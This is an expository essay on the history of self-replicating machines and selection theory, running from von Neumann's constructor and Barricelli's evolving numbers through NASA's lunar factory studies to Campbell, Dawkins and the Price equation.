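The first line stores a piece of text under the name `t`. On the second line, `print("t =", repr(t))` prints `t =` followed by the stored text in quotation marks, which reproduces the first line. Then `print(t)` prints the text without quotation marks, which reproduces the second line.

The stored text describes only the second line, just as von Neumann's description covers only D. The first command copies the text as data, as B does, and the second turns it into working machinery, as A does. The program also needs surroundings, since Python has to carry out the commands and somebody has to save the output and run it to get another generation.

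### What the offspring inherit

Von Neumann then showed how the machine could build something besides a copy of itself. If the description covers both D and any other machine F, the machine builds F as well as a new D. It also passes on a copy of the whole description, so its descendants make F too. Von Neumann thought that genes typically work in this way, since they are copied and also bring about the production of certain enzymes.

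The self-printing program can have a by-product too:

```
t = 'print("t =", repr(t)); print(t); print("# tea")'
print("t =", repr(t)); print(t); print("# tea")
```

This version prints an extra line, `# tea`, which does no harm because Python ignores anything after a `#`. If an accident changes *tea* to *sea* in the first line only, the offspring has *sea* in both lines, and every later generation prints `# sea`. If the accident happens in the second line only, the program prints `# sea` once, but its offspring goes back to *tea*. If the accident turns `print(t)` into `print(x)` in the first line, the offspring stops with an error before it has printed a second line, and no further generations follow.

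Von Neumann reached the same results for his machine. A random change to A, B or C will usually stop the machine from copying itself properly. A change in the part of the description that covers A, B or C produces sterile offspring, but a change in the part that covers F produces offspring that make a different by-product, as do their descendants. Most mutations are therefore fatal, and a few are harmless and heritable.

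Von Neumann suggested that true self-replicators must also be able to undergo inheritable mutations. He used this condition to exclude growing crystals, which copy themselves on any naive definition but which nobody wants to count as self-replicators. His machine meets the condition in a similar way to a bacterium. The variation is blind, and an improvement to the machine's body is lost in the next generation unless it is also in the description. Bicycle makers, by contrast, can copy a mechanic's improvements directly.

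McMullin and colleagues dispute the claim that changes to the constructor always end the line. A changed constructor might read descriptions differently and still produce fertile offspring, and such lines turned up when they tested the idea with evolving programs. (The design has its own weakness in such tests: in Hasegawa's experiments, programs built on it soon degenerated into ones that simply copied themselves directly.)

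### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann's design answers Hall's objection. A D that has no F but holds a description of D and F together will produce offspring with an F, so it builds something with more parts than itself. The extra complexity comes from the description. Von Neumann noted that A can build things more complex than itself only because it receives instructions whose size reflects that of the product. In a line of self-replicators, however, accidents can alter or lengthen the description, and selection can keep the changes that help. Marshall's imaginary machines needed such a mechanism to improve by natural selection.

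Von Neumann concluded more broadly that machines below some minimum level of complexity can build only simpler machines. Machines above it can build others as complex as themselves or more so, and the growth of complexity can become "explosive". In the Illinois lectures he said he had no good estimate of the minimum, but guessed that it was "in the millions" of parts, for parts as simple as the ones he used.

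The claim about machines above the threshold is much better supported than the claim about those below it. One design is enough to show that a machine can make its equal. Von Neumann would have needed a proof about all simpler machines to show that none of them could, and he did not offer one. In his later manuscript he said that he could not prove his constructions to be the best possible. He also had no definition of complexity. He took it roughly to mean the ability to do difficult and involved things, and expected a proper definition to come from studying examples, as the concepts of energy and entropy had in physics. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, notes that von Neumann left open how little organisation self-replication requires, and that Christopher Langton later showed it to be possible without a universal constructor. The threshold is therefore not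 a minimum for copying as such.

### From floating parts to a grid of cells

Floating parts are awkward to treat mathematically. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested a different framework, and in 1952 von Neumann began working out his machine on an endless grid of square cells. Each cell is in one of 29 states. At each time step, every cell follows the same rule, which determines its next state from its own present state and those of the four cells next to it.

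One of the 29 states is blank. Sixteen serve as wires that carry pulses, and four as junctions where pulses combine. The remaining eight are stages a blank cell passes through as it turns into a wire or a junction. The cells do not move, so the machine builds by extending an arm of wires into a blank area and sending pulses along it that convert blank cells, one at a time, into parts of the new machine. Other pulses turn working cells blank again. The machine reads the description from a long row of cells, as Turing's machines read a tape.

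*From Idea to Reality*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, cites a 1955 estimate that one machine and its description would occupy about 200,000 cells. This is well below von Neumann's "millions", although a cell with 29 possible states is a different kind of part from a girder. Simulating the machine copying itself once would have taken at least twice as many cells, far more than any computer of the time could handle. Von Neumann seems to have stopped work on the manuscript in 1953, before he had quite finished designing the tape unit. He had also planned a model built from neuron-like elements that tire, one that used diffusion equations, and one that included chance.

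Burks worked out how to complete the grid version, and in 1995 Pesavento published the first implementation. It used a modified rule with three more states, which let signals cross. The machine's body needed only 6,329 cells, but its description needed 145,315 cells, about 23 times as many. Making one copy took about 63 billion ticks, or two years at a thousand ticks a second, and the machine's designers had not watched it replicate when they published it. The simulator Golly now includes the machine as an example pattern, and an ordinary computer can run the whole process in minutes.

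### The comparison with DNA

Von Neumann said in 1948 that the description functions roughly as a gene, and that the copier performs the fundamental act of reproduction, the duplication of the genetic material. Oswald Avery and colleagues had identified DNA as that material four years earlier, but nobody knew its structure until James Watson and Francis Crick published it in 1953. Cells turned out to use DNA in the two ways that von Neumann's machine uses its description. Ribosomes build proteins by following instructions transcribed from DNA, much as A builds a machine from its description, while enzymes called polymerases duplicate DNA whatever it encodes, as B copies the description.

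Like many others, the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had not separated the plan from the means of carrying it out. In *What Is Life?* (1944) he wrote that chromosomes were "architect's plan and builder's craft in one". The biologist Sydney Brenner, who later won a Nobel Prize, discussed this sentence in a 1994 interview, Web of Stories' *Schrödinger's belief in calculating an organism from chromosomes*. He said Schrödinger was wrong because chromosomes contain only a description of the means of carrying out the plan, not the means themselves. Von Neumann had made this distinction clear with his A, B and C. The mistake is easy to make because the plan does describe the builder, but a description of a ribosome cannot build anything until an existing ribosome reads it.

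Von Neumann also said where the comparison fails. He thought a natural gene probably gives only general cues, not a complete description of what it helps to build. Later biology supports him. Walker and Davies (2012), in *The Algorithmic Origins of Life*, say that DNA is not a blueprint, because it doesn't contain all the information needed to reconstruct an organism. For example, it does not encode lipids, the fatty molecules that assemble themselves. A dividing cell also passes on working ribosomes and membranes along with its DNA, whereas E's offspring comes entirely from the description and the parts in the reservoir.

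When the geneticist Joshua Lederberg became interested in his work, von Neumann (1955) replied that he considered it "very incomplete" and that its terms and methods would not particularly surprise a geneticist.

### Copying, or the growth of complexity

People usually remember von Neumann for showing that a machine can copy itself, but his design is far larger than copying alone requires. Crystals copy themselves without any machinery, and *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) places his automaton at the start of a line of self-copying grid patterns that led to Langton's simple loops by 1984.

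McMullin and colleagues hold that von Neumann's main motive was to get a machine whose variations are inherited, so that complexity can grow over generations. Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, goes further and says that von Neumann wanted to find what matter needs in order to evolve, not to show how machines can copy themselves, which he considered trivial. Rocha blames the 1966 book for the common misunderstanding that self-copying was the aim.

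The evidence mostly favours this reading. In the 1948 lecture and again in the last of the Illinois talks, von Neumann introduced self-replication through the puzzle that machines make things simpler than themselves while organisms do not. He ended the lecture with the complexity threshold and the talk with inheritable mutation. The last and most ambitious of the manuscript's five questions is whether machines that build machines can progress from simpler types to more complicated ones. Burks chose the title *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, whereas von Neumann had called the lectures *Theory and Organization of Complicated Automata*. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who took part in the discussion after the 1948 lecture, also took the point to be about complexity. *A passage from McCulloch (1952) that nearly suggests Good's intelligence explosion* quotes his summary, in which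 the rule that a machine's products are simpler than itself stops holding once the machine is complex enough.

This reading also explains why von Neumann wanted a constructor that could build anything. If A can follow any description, evolution can add new abilities by changing the description without changing the machinery. The physicist Freeman Dyson, whom Taylor and Dorin quote, thought this was why organisms could keep evolving from simple to complex while keeping the same basic chemistry. He also thought discoveries since 1948 had tended to confirm it.

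But the common reading fairly describes most of what von Neumann completed. He expected to answer the manuscript's questions about construction and self-replication in full, but thought the question about evolution first needed a clearer formulation, in particular a definition of efficiency. In his letter to Lederberg, he described the work as the design of an automaton with the property of "self-reproduction". He explained how variants arise and how offspring inherit them, which are two of the three ingredients of natural selection, but said little about the third, which variants would leave more copies.

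### What the design leaves out

Von Neumann left energy out of his first design and thought of adding a battery to the list of parts later. Cells on the grid need no energy to change state, but a physical machine would have to find fuel. In a crowded reservoir, its success might depend mainly on how well it did so.

The design also cannot repair itself, although von Neumann knew how to guard against some breakdowns. In the discussion after the 1948 lecture he considered a machine that makes one error in every ten billion operations and has to perform a trillion. It will make about a hundred errors, which makes it useless. But if three such machines compare results after every operation and adopt the majority answer, the chance that the group fails is about one in 33 million. When McCulloch asked about machines that could replace their own parts after an air raid, von Neumann said they were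 certainly possible. He thought the main obstacle was materials, since damaged tissue tends to heal and metal does not. He built none of these safeguards into the self-replicator, and Taylor and Dorin judge that almost any damage from outside could disable it. Rocha agrees that the grid versions are brittle but thinks the general plan need not be. The genetic code has 64 three-letter words for only 20 amino acids, so many errors do no harm, and one could add the same kind of redundancy to a machine.

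Somebody also has to build the first E. Von Neumann called the existence of organisms "a miracle of the first magnitude". He thought only their ability to reproduce made it less miraculous, since one accident would then be enough to fill a suitable environment with them. He did not try to explain the accident. Nils Barricelli, who began experimenting with evolving numbers on the computer of von Neumann's group in 1953, did not explain it either, because his numbers could copy themselves from the start.

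Finally, E can copy itself only where ready-made parts such as welders, muscles and girders float around it, and could not do so in a field of iron ore. Von Neumann conceded that by taking these parts for granted he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", perhaps the more important half. He also held that it makes no sense to call an automaton good or bad without saying what environment it works in.

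Von Neumann's theory is about machines that copy themselves, but most technology does not copy itself. A bicycle factory uses descriptions in both of the ways he described, since fitters follow the drawings and clerks duplicate them. But people do much of the work of A, B and C, and they also decide whether a drawing is worth using again, which none of his components does.

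## The first artificial replicators, 1953 to 1980

Between 1953 and 1980 a few scientists and engineers built simple things that could copy themselves, or drew up plans for elaborate ones. Nils Barricelli, Lionel Penrose and Homer Jacobson wanted to understand how life might have begun. Edward Moore, Konrad Zuse and a NASA study team wanted factories that would multiply. These aims require different machines, because evolution needs copying errors to supply variants, while a manufacturer wants every copy to work like the last one.

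### Barricelli's numbers

Barricelli, who had taught physics in Oslo, arrived in Princeton in January 1953 and worked at night on the computer that von Neumann's group used for defence calculations by day. He wrote in *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (1962) that evolution experiments on bacteria could never fully rule out other causes of change, such as the inheritance of acquired traits. He chose to experiment on numbers because they could change only by mutation and selection.

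His world was a row of squares, and each new row was a generation. Each square was empty or held a positive or negative whole number. In an early version, which he worked out by hand, a number kept its place and put a copy of itself as many squares away as its value, so a 3 put another 3 three squares to its right, and a −3 put another −3 three squares to its left. When two numbers landed in the same square, the rule combined them into a new number, which was the mutation. For example, a 2 and a 5 that met in a previously empty square became a 7.

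These numbers varied, passed on their values and differed in how many copies they left, so the row adapted as some numbers crowded out others. But Barricelli saw that the numbers "will never become anything more complex than plain numbers", because a number can pass on only its value. He thought single genes had the same limitation, since most of those he considered came in only two versions, but 20 such genes together allow more than a million combinations. He therefore took up symbiogenesis, a theory from early twentieth-century Russian botany. In his version, genes were once independent, virus-like organisms that joined together.

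To test it, he changed the rule so that a number could multiply only with the help of a different number. Each number now moved instead of staying put. It made an extra copy only if a different number had occupied its landing square one generation earlier, and the value of that other number determined where the copy went relative to the first number's starting square.

| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
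|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This generation | | | | 5 | | | | | −3 |
| Next generation | 5 | | | | | −3 | | | 5 |

Here the 5 moves from square 4 to square 9, where the −3 stood. The −3 causes a second 5 to appear three squares to the left of square 4. The −3 moves to square 6, which was empty, so it makes no copy. A 5 on its own would keep moving forever without multiplying.

In one trial with the numbers 5, 1 and −3, the row settled within a few generations into the pattern 5, −3, 1, −3, empty, −3, 1, empty, repeated from end to end. Each generation reproduced the whole pattern five squares further along. Barricelli called such a pattern a symbioorganism, a self-copying structure made up of several self-copying members. A symbioorganism can have any number of members, and each member can change, so it has far more ways to vary than a single number.

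Symbioorganisms also formed in a row that Barricelli had filled by tossing coins. Two of them could exchange numbers when they met, much as organisms exchange genes in sexual reproduction. Several damaged neighbours could together restore the original pattern. The pattern (1, −2, 1, 1, −2, empty) lost its members one by one when it was alone. Next to the pattern (1, −1), it multiplied normally and gradually destroyed its neighbour, so Barricelli called it a parasite.

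The Princeton computer ran worlds of 512 squares for more than 5,000 generations. At first a single variety filled each world within a few hundred generations, after which collisions produced no new numbers and evolution stopped. Barricelli restarted it by using different mutation rules in different parts of the row and by exchanging stretches of numbers between several worlds that ran in parallel. He then set a symbioorganism from generation 5,000 against its relative from generation 1,800, and the earlier one vanished within 27 generations. He concluded that evolution had improved the ability to survive. The contest used the rules under which both had evolved, so it supports his conclusion only for survival in that world. He also reported that evolution slowed after generation 1,800, and that later attempts at the method mostly failed unless he used the same combination of rules. Ashford,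 Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, repeated his experiments and extended them to two dimensions. In their summary of his findings, a world with one rule throughout produced symbioorganisms but not open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new and more complex forms.

Barricelli's first paper on the subject appeared in Italian in 1954 and in English as *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes* (2026). It argued that Darwin's principle may apply to anything that reproduces and mutates, but cannot by itself start a process like biological evolution. His experiments support a narrower claim, that plain numbers stopped evolving because they had no room for more hereditary information. Symbiosis is only one way to make room, since the description in von Neumann's machine could simply get longer. Barricelli would have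 replied that a theory of evolution has to explain how a machine able to read a long description arose, so it must start with something simpler. That is a good reply, but he wrote the helper rule so that numbers could multiply only in groups. The experiments therefore show what groups can do once copying depends on them, but not why copying would come to depend on them.

### A game of Tac Tix

Barricelli next asked whether his symbioorganisms could evolve to do something other than survive. He wrote that genes needed "some toy bricks to play with", and in 1959 and 1960 he gave them Tac Tix, a variant of the game Nim. When two numbers tried to enter the same square, the symbioorganisms they belonged to played each other, and the winner got the square. A fixed program on an IBM 704 computer interpreted sixteen consecutive numbers in each symbioorganism as that symbioorganism's strategy.

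Barricelli measured skill by the number of correct final decisions the winner made. Human beginners typically made one or two in their first five games. In several of the 1960 runs, the share of symbioorganisms that played with any skill rose, and he reported a small but significant improvement over 2,300 generations. Other runs did not show the same gains. In one, a parasite evolved that hardly played and depended on its host to win games, and the host stopped improving.

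Barricelli chose the game his symbioorganisms played, though he did not pick the winners as a pigeon breeder would. According to Taylor and Dorin's *From Idea to Reality*, the media scholar Alexander Galloway objected that a ready-made game limited how far evolution could go, because the game did not evolve along with the players. Barricelli seems to have recognized this problem. In 1987 he suggested a world in which symbioorganisms could evolve something like membranes and so shape their own surroundings, but he left it to others to program.

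### Wooden blocks and a model railway

The British geneticist Lionel Penrose made replicators out of wood. He published the simplest with his son Roger in 1957. It used blocks of two shapes, A and B, in a channel too low for them to pass one another. Shaking the channel made loose blocks collide but never link. If Penrose first added a pair hooked together as A-B, loose blocks that bumped into it tipped and hooked together as A-B too. A pair hooked as B-A produced only B-A pairs.

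The pair is its own pattern, so it needs no separate description, universal constructor or copier. The shaking supplies the energy, some of which the linked blocks store. But the system has only two heritable forms and cannot produce a third. Penrose later built models in which longer chains of blocks copied themselves, somewhat as strands of DNA do, and argued that such chains could mutate and undergo natural selection. In 1958 an article in the *Montreal Gazette* raised the concern that work of this kind might lead to a replicator that got "out of control", although Penrose's blocks multiplied only while he shook them.

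In 1958 Homer Jacobson, a chemist at Brooklyn College, published a description of a replicator made from a model railway. Two kinds of self-propelled car ran round an oval track with sidings. Type A cars held instructions on a device inspired by punched cards, while type B cars could sense passing cars and switch the points. Jacobson parked a coupled A and B on one siding. The pair picked out another A and another B as they passed and diverted them into the next siding to form a second pair.

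Unlike Penrose's blocks, Jacobson's cars carry instructions, but nothing copies them. Every A car already has the full set before it joins a pair. If someone altered the parent's instructions, the offspring would still have the old ones, so a population of these trains could not evolve through changes to its instructions. Jacobson sketched a version that would copy the instructions too, but did not build it. He admitted that his models were "simple assemblies of complex parts", the reverse of living things.

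Both devices copy themselves only in surroundings that someone designed for the purpose. In 1962 the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby gave an extreme example of this dependence on surroundings when he pointed out that a yawn reproduces itself among people.

### Factories that multiply

In *Artificial Living Plants* (1956), the American mathematician Edward Moore proposed a machine that would stand on a seashore, take power from sunlight, and extract materials from air, sea water and sand. It would make these into wires, gears and pipes, and assemble a copy of itself. The owner could harvest the machines for materials they contained, such as magnesium. Moore preferred this to a normal factory because a factory produces goods at a constant rate, whereas if every machine copied itself once a year, one would become more than a billion in 30 years (quoted in Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating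 Machines*, 2004).

Moore thought such a machine might take five to ten years and $50–70 million to develop, or several decades and hundreds of millions if things went badly. He expected the chemical engineering to be the hardest part. The plants would have to be small or very thin, because the energy needed to build one grows with its mass, while the sunlight it catches grows with its surface area. They would also need wheels or a propeller so that the offspring could move out of their parents' shade.

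His economic test was whether the plants could double faster than money at compound interest. At 5 per cent, money doubles in about 14 years, so a plant that took 20 years to copy itself would be a worse investment than a savings account. Harvesting also slows the plants' growth in number. If each plant makes one copy a year, harvesting half of them every year only keeps their number steady.

Moore also advised against giving such a machine the ability to evolve, "lest it take on undesirable characteristics". He did not explain the danger, but it follows from how selection works. A plant that put less into producing magnesium and more into copying itself, or that did not go to be harvested, would leave more offspring than one that served its owner well.

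In a 1957 lecture in Berlin, the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse imagined a workshop with enough different machines to make a copy of every one of them. He asked what the simplest such workshop would be from which a complete industrial plant could grow, and called it the technical germ-cell. Engineers might one day grow factories from it instead of building them. In 1967 he added the idea of a *Rahmen*, or frame, meaning everything a replicator's surroundings must provide, such as energy, finished parts, tools and information. The less the frame has to provide, the more independent the replicator is. *More Recent Developments*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, notes that Zuse was willing to leave the control system in the frame, although he saw that this made it doubtful whether the workshop copied itself. He began to build an assembly machine, the SRS72, but abandoned it in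 1974.

NASA became interested in self-replicating machines because of the cost of carrying equipment into space. In 1979 a working group considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of machinery. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group estimated that this would take 6,000 years with ordinary machinery and less than 20 with machinery that copied itself. A ten-week summer study followed in 1980. Its leaders at first avoided the controversial subject of full self-replication, but NASA's head, Robert Frosch, insisted that somebody look at it, and four participants formed their own team.

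The team's report, in NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), proposed a factory that would grow from a 100-ton "seed". In the design Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe, robots would melt lunar soil into a floor of basalt slabs and dig up more soil as ore. Other machinery would extract useful elements, make parts and assemble them, all under a roof of solar cells. The seed would take a year to set up, and could then make its own weight in machinery every year.

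If each seed built one copy a year, the factory could produce about 51,000 tons a year after ten years. Freitas and Zachary calculated that it could reach about a million tons if all the machines worked together on each new unit, because each unit would be finished sooner and could then help build the next. Money grows faster with continuous than with yearly compounding for the same reason. Both figures depend on the factory never having to wait for a part it cannot make.

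The team planned to begin with a robot that assembled another robot from large ready-made pieces, then move to smaller pieces, and finally to the machines that make the pieces. NASA never funded the plan. The team also worried about evolution, and thought that a machine that could reproduce in unpredictable surroundings would probably need some ability to reprogram itself. That makes Moore's advice harder to follow, because the flexibility that keeps a factory running on the Moon could also change what the factory does.

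### Closure

Von Neumann assumed a reservoir of ready-made parts, so he avoided the problem of closure, which is whether a set of machines can make all its own parts. Closure would be hard to achieve for, for example, a 1,000-kilogram workshop with a furnace, a lathe and an assembly robot.

| Parts | Weight | Can the workshop make them? |
|---|---|---|
| Frames and other castings | 700 kg | Yes, with the furnace |
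| Shafts, gears and screws | 250 kg | Yes, with the lathe |
| Ball bearings | 40 kg | No |
| Microchips | 10 kg | No |

The workshop makes 95 per cent of its own weight, so every kilogram of bought parts yields 20 kilograms of new workshop. But the number of workshops cannot keep doubling for long on a fixed supply of parts. If it doubled every year, the first ten years would take 51 tons of bearings and chips, half of it in the last year. If the supplier delivered only 500 kilograms a year, ten new workshops would appear each year, however many already existed. The supplier would therefore control the growth, which is why Freitas and Merkle later suggested keeping people in control of a replicator's supplies as a safety measure.

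The alternative is to add machines that make the missing parts. A bearing grinder would supply bearings, but it needs grinding wheels, which the workshop may not be able to make either. Freitas and Zachary give a test for whether this process ends. Suppose ten kinds of part are missing, and supplying each kind adds, on average, 0.5 new kinds to the list. The successive additions are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, which total 20, so the workshop can be completed. If the average is 0.9, the total is 100. If it is one or more, the process never ends.

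Weight is a poor guide to how close a workshop is to closure, because ten kilograms of microchips may require a whole chip factory. The studies that Freitas and Zachary cite put closure at 90–96 per cent for particular space factories, but left out light items that are hard to make, such as electronics and bearings, which engineers called "vitamin parts". The machines must also make every kind of part in sufficient quantity and fast enough. A factory needs energy and information too. A lunar factory that people steered from Earth might make all its own parts and still lack closure in information.

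Butler claimed in *Erewhon* that industry as a whole breeds, although no single steam engine does. Freitas and Zachary agree with him about parts. They write that machines in the world economy can "clearly" make all the parts of machines, because the machines that make all other machines are themselves machines. An economy passes this test more easily than a workshop because it already contains a supplier for most of the parts a new machine needs. Freitas and Zachary did not know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

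But their argument shows only that machines take part in making every machine, not that they can do it alone. People design the parts, load and repair the equipment, and decide what to make, so industry comes near closure only if people are counted as part of it. Freitas and Zachary allow for this when they write that "manned machine economies can also self-replicate". They also describe a Japanese factory, announced in 1980, in which robots would build other robots almost without human help, though it was to employ 100 supervisors.

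## Selection as a general theory of change, from 1952 to today

While engineers were planning self-replicating factories, a few economists, psychologists and philosophers asked whether selection could act on things other than organisms and machines. In 1950 the American economist Armen Alchian suggested that markets select among firms. He argued that managers cannot know which plan will earn the most, but firms that happen to make money survive and attract imitators while others close. Economists can therefore still predict what kinds of firm will become common.

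### Penrose's objection

Another economist, Edith Penrose, attacked this idea in 1952, along with two comparisons between firms and organisms by Kenneth Boulding. She accepted colourful comparisons that help a reader follow an argument, but wrote that a comparison explains something only if there is reason to think the two processes have enough in common. Firms and organisms fail this test, she argued, because people run firms for profit. Economists who treat an innovation as a chance mutation leave it unexplained, although it makes sense as something people were trying to do.

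Penrose also argued that biological language makes the growth of firms seem natural, even inevitable, and distracts from questions of public policy. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, points out that later readers mostly ignored this second argument. In a footnote, Penrose quoted John D. Rockefeller, who called the growth of a large business "merely a survival of the fittest" and compared it to a prize rose that needs the sacrifice of the buds around it. The rose is a poor example of a law of nature, since a gardener has to cut off the buds. Levallois connects Penrose's suspicion of biological language with the politics of the McCarthy years, but admits having no direct evidence that politics dictated her view.

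Penrose's main objection is strong against anyone who expects selection to explain where new products come from, but weaker against Alchian, who wanted to explain which firms last. This is because selection can act on differences that people created on purpose. Late in life Penrose praised the growth of evolutionary thinking in economics and told the economist Geoffrey Hodgson that she had revised her opinion.

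### Blind variation and selective retention

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that every real gain in knowledge, from an animal finding its way around an obstacle to a scientist finding a theory, comes from "blind variation and selective retention". The process needs a source of variations, a consistent way of selecting among them, and a way of keeping the selected ones.

Campbell had two answers to the objection that engineers do not seem to work blindly. First, a search can be blind without being random. A radar beam sweeps the sky in a fixed order, but it is blind because its direction does not depend on where the aircraft are. Second, he accepted that people use shortcuts, such as a formula that saves an engineer from building a hundred bridges to see which ones stand, but he traced the discovery of the formula back to blind trials. In his view, foresight relies on knowledge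 gained through past selection, and anyone who goes beyond that knowledge is working blindly again.

Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, notes that Campbell took care not to base his theory on Darwin's and did not cite him. Alexander Bain had published similar ideas in 1855, four years before the *Origin*. Darwin bought Bain's book on a family friend's recommendation but never read it.

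Campbell gave examples of blindness but no exact definition. Simonton defines it by how much a person knows in advance about whether an idea will work. This knowledge, v, runs from 0 (ignorance) to 1 (certainty), and an idea is blind to the extent that v is low. He then scores the creativity of an idea as

(1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

where p is high if the idea comes to mind at once and u is how useful it turns out to be. An unusual idea (p = 0.1) that proves very useful (u = 0.9) and that its creator had half expected to work (v = 0.5) scores about 0.41. A mathematician who solves an equation with a standard formula scores 0, since nothing about the result is a surprise.

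This definition settles too much in advance, because if an idea counts as creative only when its success is a surprise, no study of inventors could show that creative ideas aren't blind. Cziko's *Without Miracles* acknowledges that a theory of this kind can look like a tautology, but replies that it can also take a form that evidence could refute. Campbell's claim about *all* gains in knowledge has that form, since it would be false if someone reliably knew what would work without drawing on any earlier trials, their own or anyone else's.

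### Firms with inherited routines

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter gave purpose a role in an evolutionary theory of firms in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their theory, routines play the role of genes. Routines are a firm's regular ways of making things, hiring people, setting prices and doing research. A firm mostly does this year what it did last year, and it takes its routines to any new plant it opens.

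In Nelson and Winter's model of economic growth, each firm has a technique that uses certain amounts of labour and capital. A firm that earns enough keeps its technique. One that earns too little tries techniques close to its own or looks at what rivals do, and switches if it finds something cheaper. Profitable firms also expand, so their techniques account for more of the industry's output. The model could produce growth much like that of the United States between 1909 and 1949, which Robert Solow had explained with an economy of perfectly calculating firms. Economists can therefore explain this growth without assuming perfect calculation, but since both theories fit the figures, the fit does not show which is right.

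Nelson and Winter called their theory "unabashedly Lamarckian", after the French naturalist Lamarck, who believed that organisms pass on improvements they acquire during their lives. Firms pass on what they learn, and they look for new methods when the old ones fail. Other researchers put more weight on selection. *Evolution at the Origins of Life?* describes organizational ecology, which explains the variety of firms and other organisations mainly by selection acting on whole populations.

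Hodgson and the management theorist Thorbjørn Knudsen went further, arguing that variation, inheritance and selection explain change in any domain that has them, a view called generalized Darwinism. Nelson disagreed in 2007. He wanted economists to start from what firms do and fit the theory to that, while Hodgson and Knudsen wanted to start from a good general theory and draw testable hypotheses from it. Levallois doubts that analysis alone will ever settle this dispute.

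### Memes, interactors and algorithms

Richard Dawkins had meanwhile made the replicator central to his account of evolution. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976) he proposed that human culture contains a second kind of replicator besides genes, the meme, a unit of culture that people copy from one another, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of making pots. *Universal Darwinism and Human History* quotes his claim that new replicators tend to take over and "start a new kind of evolution of their own". A meme can therefore spread because it is good at getting copied, even if it doesn't benefit its carriers. Butler's machines overtook people in much the same way, because at each step they were useful enough for someone to make another.

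In his 1983 essay "Universal Darwinism", Dawkins argued that selection must explain complex adaptation wherever in the universe it occurs. He thought Lamarck's theory would fail to explain it even on planets where organisms pass on acquired traits. Most acquired changes are injuries or wear, so some mechanism must first pick out the improvements, and only selection could have produced that mechanism. His argument closely resembles Campbell's argument about foresight.

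The philosopher David Hull thought that Dawkins's replicators explained only part of how selection works. In 1980 he distinguished them from interactors, which interact with their environment as wholes and so affect which replicators leave more copies. Genes are usually replicators and bodies interactors. Hull later applied the distinction to science, after years of watching rival schools of biological classification fight for influence. He treated ideas as the replicators and scientists as the interactors, who compete for credit but need one another's work and citations to get it. With bicycles, the drawing would be the replicator and the bicycle on the road the interactor. Hull's scheme also allows a bicycle to be both, as it would be if a rival copied it directly.

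In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described natural selection as an algorithm, a procedure with three features. It works in any material, just as long division works in pencil or ink. Each step is simple enough to need no intelligence. If the steps run without mistakes, the result is certain. For example, a knockout tournament of coin-tossing among 1,024 people will always produce someone who has won ten tosses in a row without any skill.

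The example also shows that selection is certain to produce winners but may not produce improvement. The winners will be better than the losers only if something about them caused their success and their successors inherit it. Whether culture meets these conditions depends on what happens when one person learns from another.

### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price published a way to separate selection from everything else that can change a population in 1970. In words, it takes an older generation and a newer one and adds up two causes of the difference between them:

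W × ΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is the value of a trait in one member of the older generation, w is the number of copies that member leaves, and Δz is the average trait value of its copies minus z. W is the average of w, and ΔZ is the change in the population's average trait value. E means the average over the older generation. Cov, the covariance, is the average of w × z minus W times the average of z, so it is positive when members with more of the trait tend to leave more copies.

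The first term on the right is selection, and the second is transmission, the change between a thing and its copies. The equation is true by arithmetic alone. Each copy has a trait value of z plus some difference, so the average of w × (z + Δz) over the older generation equals W times the new average. Subtracting W times the old average from both sides gives the equation.

In the flask of bacteria whose resistant share rose from 10 to 18 per cent in one generation, a resistant cell counts as 1 and any other cell as 0. The average cell leaves 1.1 cells, and the covariance between resistance and the number of cells left is 0.09. The transmission term is zero because daughter cells are exactly like their mothers. Dividing 0.09 by 1.1 gives the whole rise, about 8 percentage points.

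In culture, the transmission term is rarely zero. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) uses the example of songs that vary in predictability. Suppose four singers know songs with 2, 4, 6 and 8 surprising notes. Listeners admire difficult songs, so the singers who know them attract more of the four learners, but the learners forget some of the surprising notes and replace them with obvious ones.

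| Surprising notes in teacher's song | Learners | Surprising notes in learners' songs | Notes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 and 5 | 5 |

The teachers' songs average 5 notes. If learners sang exactly what they heard, their songs would average 6.5 notes, so selection contributes +1.5. But the four learners lose eight notes in total, so transmission contributes −2 and the new average is 4.5. The songs have become simpler even though every choice of teacher favoured difficult ones.

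Nettle simulated this with 1,000 singers over 20 generations. Each learner had five teachers. In one version, learners preferred teachers with simple songs and copied them accurately. In another, they chose teachers at random but simplified what they learned. In a third, they preferred difficult songs and simplified them even more. The average song became simpler along almost the same curve each time, although selection caused the change in the first version, was absent in the second and favored difficult songs in the third.

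A trend towards better design is therefore not evidence of selection in culture. Nettle thinks Darwin may have wrongly inferred selection from such a trend in words. When short forms replace long ones, speakers may be choosing them, as Darwin supposed, or they may be shortening the words they learn. Similarly, if bicycles get safer every year, riders may be rejecting dangerous models, or makers may be improving whatever they copy. The transmission term includes both forgetting, which is negative, and deliberate improvement, which is positive, so Penrose's objection amounts to the claim that this term is large and positive in business.

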